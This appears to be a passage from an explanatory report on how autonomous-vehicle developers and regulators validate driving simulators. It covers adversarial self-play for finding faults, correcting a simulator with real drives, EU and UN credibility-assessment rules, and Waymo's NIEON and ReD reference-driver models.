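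Suppose real drivers make 30 dangerous moves per million miles and other drivers avert 90% of the resulting crashes, while simulated drivers make 300 and avert 99%. Both groups have 3 crashes per million miles, but the simulation would show only a tenth of the crashes that an autonomous vehicle's dangerous moves would cause in real traffic, as with the forgiving drivers in the previous section. Tuning the simulation to match the total crash rate can't rule this out. Liu and colleagues name realistic human behaviour over longer periods as an unsolved problem, and they had no real measurements of density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with their simulated traffic.

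The test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, used the tuned traffic and gave the system exact positions instead of camera images. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours on several 36-core servers. The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025) describes an earlier test of the same software in the same simulator, which gave 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. More than half of the drop in the ratio comes from raising the human benchmark from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

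This vehicle hardly needs importance sampling, because it crashes about once every 330 miles and ordinary simulated traffic would produce 100 crashes in around 33,000 miles. The method matters most for vehicles that crash about as rarely as human drivers do, but errors in the traffic model are also hardest to detect for those vehicles.

### Adversaries that look for faults

The test laps also exposed faults in Autoware that nobody had thought to test for. At a small roundabout, a car edging in at one particular position made the software plan a new path and then freeze. Liu and colleagues reported the bug, and the developers fixed it. In another case, the software kept taking its right of way when other cars forced their way in, causing repeated collisions. Unlike a crash rate, these findings show engineers what to repair, and they are useful however often such situations arise on real roads.

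A simulator built only to find faults can therefore ignore probabilities and make the traffic as hostile as it likes. But an adversary rewarded only for crashes soon learns to cause ones that no driver could avoid. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, presented at the ECCV computer-vision conference in 2024, address this by training two policies with different aims. Most of the team worked at Waabi, a self-driving company. A teacher controls some of the cars in a scene and tries to make the student, which controls the rest, crash. The teacher's reward is, in simplified form,

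$$R_{\text{teacher}} = \text{student's crashes} - \text{teacher's own crashes} + \beta \cdot \text{realism}$$

To compute the middle term, the teacher drives every car in the same scene, including those the student drove. The teacher gains 1 if it cuts in so sharply that the student crashes. It loses at least as much if it also crashes when driving the student's cars, so it gains nothing from an unavoidable crash. The realism term rewards the teacher for staying close to recorded driving in both runs. The student's reward penalises crashes and departures from recorded driving. As the student improves, the teacher has to find harder scenes that can still be driven without a crash.

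The teacher could gain an unfair advantage by making the attacking cars cut in sharply on the student and gently on itself. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by replaying the attacking cars' actions from one version of the scenario in the other. They also split the teacher into an adversary and a demonstrator with separate networks, so that the demonstrator can't rely on coordination that the student couldn't learn.

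They tested the student on a motorway dataset and on more than 100 dangerous scenes that engineers had designed by hand, with abrupt cut-ins and hard braking:

| Method | Collisions, dangerous scenes | Collisions, recorded motorway | Distance from recording after 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40.4% | 1.88% | 5.70 m |
| Ordinary self-play, hand-designed reward | 13.7% | 0.99% | 20.2 m |
| Adversarial search without a teacher that learns | 12.7% | 1.42% | 5.80 m |
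| Asymmetric self-play | 8.2% | 0.00% | 5.76 m |

The ordinary self-play here predates GIGAFLOW, so it doesn't show what billions of steps of training would achieve. The gain over adversarial search is better evidence for the teacher. In matching runs, removing the teacher's solvability term cut the student's crash rate in the dangerous scenes from 8.8% to 2.1%, but raised it in motorway cases from zero to 1.75%, because the student had become over-cautious and swerved for no reason.

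The teacher also found faults in drivers it had not trained against. The team used it to create dangerous scenes for a complete driving system that works from simulated laser-scanner data, then retrained the system on those scenes. The retrained system had a 93% success rate in the dangerous scenes, compared with 40% for a version trained on ordinary motorway traffic.

None of this gives a crash rate. The teacher's network outputs a single steering angle and acceleration without a probability, so importance weights cannot be calculated. The number of failures also depends on how thoroughly the teacher searches for them. When Zhang and colleagues froze the student, the teacher's score kept rising even though the student was no worse than before.

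Tests with fixed scenes have the same limit. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware separately on 14 driving skills, choosing test cases to cover a range of difficulty. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk, and crashed in 2.6% of unprotected left turns. If the car met 1,000 left turns of that difficulty for every such pedestrian, the turns would cause about 26 crashes for every 0.8 involving a pedestrian. Deciding which problem to fix first therefore requires a model of how often each situation occurs.

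### Correcting the simulator with real drives

Since the traffic model is the weak point, developers can use a small amount of real driving to measure how far off the simulator is. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, from NVIDIA and Harvard, do this with control variates, a standard way of reducing random error. They collect $n$ real drives, simulate each of the same situations, and add $k$ situations that they only simulate:

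$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta\,G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta\,G_i\right)$$

$F_i$ is a real measurement, $G_i$ is its simulated counterpart, and $G'_j$ is a measurement from a situation that exists only in simulation. With $\beta=1$, the estimate is the simulated average plus the average gap between reality and simulation. If the simulator always puts the nearest car a metre too far away, adding the average gap corrects the error.

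One test used 138 real drives through intersections and 781 additional simulated ones. The resulting estimate of the average distance to the nearest vehicle was as precise as one from 807 real drives. The simulations helped this much because the simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995. In a test of a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%. The driving simulator had an advantage because it reconstructed the same drives it was compared with. A new version of the driving software may drive differently, and the developer would need new real drives to check whether the correlation still holds.

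Luo and colleagues caution that their method covers averages and may miss safety-critical behaviour. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, the real crash count is always zero and there is no gap to learn from.

Near misses are common enough to compare between simulation and real traffic, but a reliable comparison still takes a lot of driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an invented example with 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator looks too optimistic, but the difference could be due to chance, and the real rate could also be twice the simulated one. The paper proposes a Bayesian calculation. The developer starts with some degree of trust in the simulator and revises it as paired results come in. Simulated runs would support a safety claim only once there was, say,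 a 95% probability that the real failure rate was no worse than the simulated one.

Developers need fewer real miles to check how often the causes of crashes occur than to check the crash rate itself. In the cut-in example, the simulator's crash rate is 0.5 per million encounters and the true rate is 1. A developer would need about 16 million real encounters to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at 95% confidence. Detecting that real drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, when simulated drivers do so once in 20,000, would take about 160,000. The developer could then correct the cut-in rate and use the simulator to estimate how often the vehicle crashes after a dangerous cut-in. It is harder to check how often people avert crashes that the vehicle's mistakes would otherwise cause, because that requires data from real drivers who have faced those mistakes.

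## What regulators and safety assessors ask of a simulator

Developers can decide for themselves how far to trust their simulators, but an authority that approves vehicles needs evidence it can check. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 has set detailed rules since 2022 for type approval (permission to sell a model of vehicle) of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may submit results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An authority may not approve a vehicle on simulation alone, and must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, such as merging into an occupied lane.

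The regulation also sets out a credibility assessment, a procedure for deciding which simulator results an authority can accept. The manufacturer writes a "simulation handbook", and the authority examines it and may run physical tests. The manufacturer chooses the measures and thresholds and has to justify them, so there is no common pass mark. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, explains in non-binding guidance that simulators vary too much for one set of thresholds to fit them all.

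### The rules in late 2026

The EU rules will soon have an international counterpart. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). WP.29 wrote two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. Countries that apply the first text, UN Regulation 185, recognise one another's approvals. Each country has to bring the second, a global technical regulation, into its own law.

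| Text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | in force |
| UN Regulation 185 | counts as adopted at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object |
| Global technical regulation | approved in June 2026, awaiting national decisions |
| UN guidance on interpreting both UN texts | draft, with possible adoption in March 2027 |

The date for Regulation 185 follows from a United Nations (2026) notice sent on 30 July, which gave treaty members six months to object. The date for the guidance comes from GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

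The UN texts rely less on set driving tests than the EU's do. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the UN texts put more weight on how the manufacturer manages safety, on monitoring after sale, and on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also has to show that its simulators, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. A late amendment to the global text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain, meaning the whole set of programs behind a virtual test.

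In January, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) to seek comments that would help form the government's position. The agency asked about conflicts with existing US standards and effects on innovation. Treaty members are expected to start incorporating the regulation, in whole or in part, but a country that can't do so only has to notify WP.29 of the reason, so the June vote did not by itself change US law. The British delegation welcomed the drafts. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the target that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

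### Stating what the simulation is for

A credibility assessment under the EU rules starts with the purpose of the simulation. The manufacturer describes the test objective, the modelling assumptions and the known limits, and considers how much harm a wrong result could do. The JRC ranks uses of simulation on a four-level scale. At the first level, engineers use simulation only to get to know the system. At the second, they use it to pick critical cases for physical testing. At the third, simulation replaces some physical tests. At the fourth, it replaces all of them, which EU law does not allow for a whole vehicle.

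An Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) car stays in one lane and ignores other cars until they are directly ahead, and these limits are easy to write down. A learned driver's limits emerge only through testing. For example, an assessor could not have predicted from a description of the network that the self-play drivers of Cornelisse and colleagues would often fail when their goals lay behind them. However, a manufacturer can propose learned traffic for purposes that IDM can't serve, such as testing how a vehicle negotiates a merge.

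Learned traffic also makes it harder to show which situations a test covered. Under Regulation 185, assessors have to judge whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough of the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs, though Foretellix has an interest in the subject because it sells software for measuring test coverage. An engineer who scripts a cut-in with an 8 m gap can count that case as covered before the test starts. With learned traffic, the engineer sets starting positions and driving styles, then has to check which cut-ins happened.

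### Checking the code

Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended. The JRC suggests comparing results with a known mathematical solution where one exists. IDM has such a solution: the car in the earlier worked example should settle about 19 m behind its leader, so a program that gives 15 m has a bug. Nobody can calculate in advance how long a learned driver should wait at a roundabout, so for a learned driver this check covers only the rest of the simulator.

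Another check is to shorten the time step and see whether the results stay the same. If an IDM simulation gives different traffic at 0.05 s than at 0.1 s, the longer step is too coarse. GIGAFLOW's policy learned to make a decision every 0.3 s, and letting it decide more often would give it faster reactions, which would change the driver being simulated rather than simulate the same driver more accurately. Engineers can still use shorter time steps for the car's physics between decisions.

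Training helps find some bugs, such as the tiny gaps between lanes that GIGAFLOW's drivers exposed. Agents in training usually drive farther than hand-written traffic and, unlike it, search for behaviour that earns more reward.

The EU rules also require a sensitivity analysis, which identifies the parameters with the largest effect on the results. An engineer can vary IDM's six parameters one at a time. GIGAFLOW's network has about three million, none with a meaning such as "following distance", so its reward weights are more useful to vary. An assessor would want to know which weights change the crash rate of the vehicle under test, but the published analysis of GIGAFLOW's settings examined which settings change the drivers' paths.

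### Comparing the simulator with the road

Validation means checking whether the simulator matches reality closely enough for its purpose. The manufacturer picks measures such as speed, time to collision or the moment a car starts braking, and sets limits on how far simulated and real values may differ. It can validate the parts separately or the whole toolchain together. The EU text lists "road user interaction" as part of the simulated environment, alongside the road network and weather.

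The JRC's worked examples cover laser scanners, radar, lane-detection cameras and vehicle motion, but include no model of driver behavior. To check a model of a car's motion, an engineer can jerk the steering wheel by the same angle ten times on a track and compare each run with the simulation. Checking a model of human reactions the same way would mean making the same dangerous move in front of ten unsuspecting drivers.

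Replaying real drives only partly solves this problem. The JRC suggests validating the whole toolchain in three stages. In the first two, the simulated vehicle repeats the path of a real drive while engineers compare its sensor and perception outputs with those from the real drive. The driving software controls the vehicle only in the last stage. Traffic replayed from the recording can't react to the vehicle, and the EU regulation classes such tests as open loop.

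The guidance also suggests statistical tests of the hypothesis that the model is accurate. Such a test rejects the model only if the data are strong enough, so the less real data a manufacturer has, the more easily a poor simulator passes. In the invented example from the previous section, with near misses in 3.4% of real scenarios and 2.25% of simulated ones, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.14. The simulator passes at the usual 5% threshold, although it may be missing a third of near misses. It would be safer to make the manufacturer show that the difference is smaller than an agreed margin, so that a lack of data counts against the simulator.

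One of the JRC's grading tables, adapted from engineering simulation, grades how a model works. It gives the top grade to models in which every part follows from physics and the lowest to models that only fit data, because those can't be trusted outside the range of that data. Applied literally, the table would give an imitation model like SMART the lowest grade, however well it scored on realism. IDM would do little better, since a driver's preference for a 1.5 s gap doesn't follow from physics. A driver trained purely by self-play doesn't fit the table, because it hasn't been fitted to human data and its behaviour in new situations depends on the assumption that drivers maximise a reward. Maximising a reward may not produce the behaviour of human drivers.

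Most learned drivers assign a probability to every action, so an assessor can calculate how likely the model was to do what real drivers did in recordings it was not trained on. This comparison is harder with plain IDM, which gives a single acceleration, so every departure from it has to be treated as noise.

### Estimating the uncertainty

The manufacturer must next estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and basic assumptions, work out how far each could shift the results, and then add a safety margin. The EU text distinguishes randomness that nobody can remove from ignorance that more data could reduce.

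If the manufacturer knows only that other drivers prevent between 90% and 99% of the crashes that the vehicle's cut-ins would otherwise cause, the crash rate could lie anywhere in a tenfold range. Only data on how people respond to such cut-ins, not more simulated driving, would narrow that range.

For IDM, an engineer can fit a range of values for each parameter to real drivers, run the simulation with many random combinations of those values and see how much the result varies. A neural network's parameters cannot be measured on a road. The closest substitute is to train several networks from different random starting points, which is practical for self-play now that fast simulators have made training faster.

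The EU text also suggests comparing different modelling approaches to see how much their basic assumptions affect the results. Distelzweig and colleagues did this, in effect, when they tested the hand-written planner PDM-Closed in eight kinds of simulated traffic. Its scores ranged from 47.7 to 67.1. A manufacturer properly following the suggestion would report that whole range, though even this could be too narrow, since all eight kinds of traffic might misrepresent human driving in the same direction.

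### Keeping track of versions

Manufacturers have to store every toolchain version used to produce certification data, record what changed between releases, and trace each result to the version that produced it. Simulators with random elements must also be able to repeat a run exactly. A frozen network is a single file, so these requirements are easy to meet in principle for a learned driver.

Updates are harder to assess. The JRC reproduces a NASA scale that rates a new release by how much the model and its use have changed, from a new model at the bottom to a nearly identical one at the top. Raising IDM's time gap from 1.5 s to 2 s is a small change with fairly predictable effects. Further training, like the 15 minutes that taught Cornelisse and colleagues' drivers to make U-turns, leaves the code and the network's structure the same. An assessor who compared only the code and structure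 would rate the new version as nearly identical, even if its behaviour had changed in other situations. The manufacturer should repeat the validation after each round of training, however short.

The manufacturer also has to document the data behind the traffic model. An imitation model can be traced to the recordings it was trained on. For self-play, the equivalent records are the reward, the maps and the training schedule, which the EU text does not list. If the traffic comes from a supplier, the manufacturer has to explain why it trusts the supplier's work. However, the credibility rules don't require the traffic to have been trained separately from the vehicle, so a manufacturer could comply fully while testing its car among copies of its own driving policy.

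### No specific rule for learned traffic

As of early December 2026, neither the EU's credibility rules nor the JRC's guidance contains a provision specific to learned road users. The paragraphs of Regulation 185 that Foretellix quotes contain none either, and apply regardless of what controls the traffic. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir praises the regulation for being technology-neutral. Neutrality is useful here because a rule written around today's self-play methods would soon be out of date. But these texts don't help an assessor with the questions that matter most for learned traffic, such as whether the simulated road users have the same habits as the vehicle being tested.

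The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added a relevant driving test in March 2026. It also lifted a limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for cars that park themselves, and left the credibility assessment unchanged. In one of the new test scenarios, the automated car must yield to a car with right of way that reaches a junction at about the same time. The realism score leaves out who goes first, which this scenario tests. The test checks only the vehicle being approved, though, not the simulated drivers it may have been trained with.

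More guidance may follow. A UN group on artificial intelligence in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. There is also an effort to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules, but how it will treat uncertainty, safety margins and levels of credibility is still unsettled, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*.

### Waymo's reference driver

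Developers have published some evidence of their own, such as Luo and colleagues' comparison of real drives with their simulated reconstructions. In its recent publications, Waymo instead examines how well a good human driver would have done in the same encounter.

Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. It has no fixed reaction time. Its response is timed from the moment events surprise the driver, so it reacts quickly if the car ahead brakes hard and more slowly if the danger develops gradually (Waymo, 2022). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, ran both NIEON and Waymo's software through reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%, so NIEON left more than twice as much risk. The sample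 is small and Waymo built both drivers, but the dangerous moves came from real crashes rather than simulated traffic.

In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON developed with TU Delft (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep events close to what it expects and prefers. ReD predicts what other road users might do and updates those predictions as the situation unfolds. Surprise builds up when events depart from the predictions, and the model then picks the manoeuvre with the best predicted outcome. It can also slow down early to avoid a conflict.

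The preprint behind ReD, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), presents a model meant to reproduce which manoeuvre people choose, when they react and how likely they are to crash, and tests it in three very different collision scenarios. Three is a reasonable start, but few for a model that Waymo suggests could be run on thousands of scenarios. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely ReD matches people.

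ReD takes the place of the vehicle under test, whereas learned traffic surrounds that vehicle. ReD also represents a careful and competent driver, the standard in the British act, while realistic traffic must also include distracted and reckless drivers. ReD would be useful for deciding who was at fault in a simulated crash. For example, running it through the 187 Waymax scenes in which GIGAFLOW's policy collided would show how many of those crashes a careful human driver might have avoided.

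Comparing a vehicle with ReD also cancels out some errors in the simulated traffic. Suppose the vehicle makes twice as many dangerous cut-ins as ReD. If the simulated drivers avoid crashes more often than real drivers would, both crash counts will be too low, but the vehicle will still crash twice as often as ReD. The comparison fails if the traffic responds differently to the two. Traffic trained alongside the vehicle would share its habits about who goes first but not ReD's, so the vehicle would look safer than it is.

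Waymo says the approach could extend to other kinds of driver behaviour, which would bring it closer to a traffic model. The company is also working with standards bodies on how to use such reference drivers. It has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can compare the model with people in new situations, but a rival company can't use that code to test a product it intends to sell.
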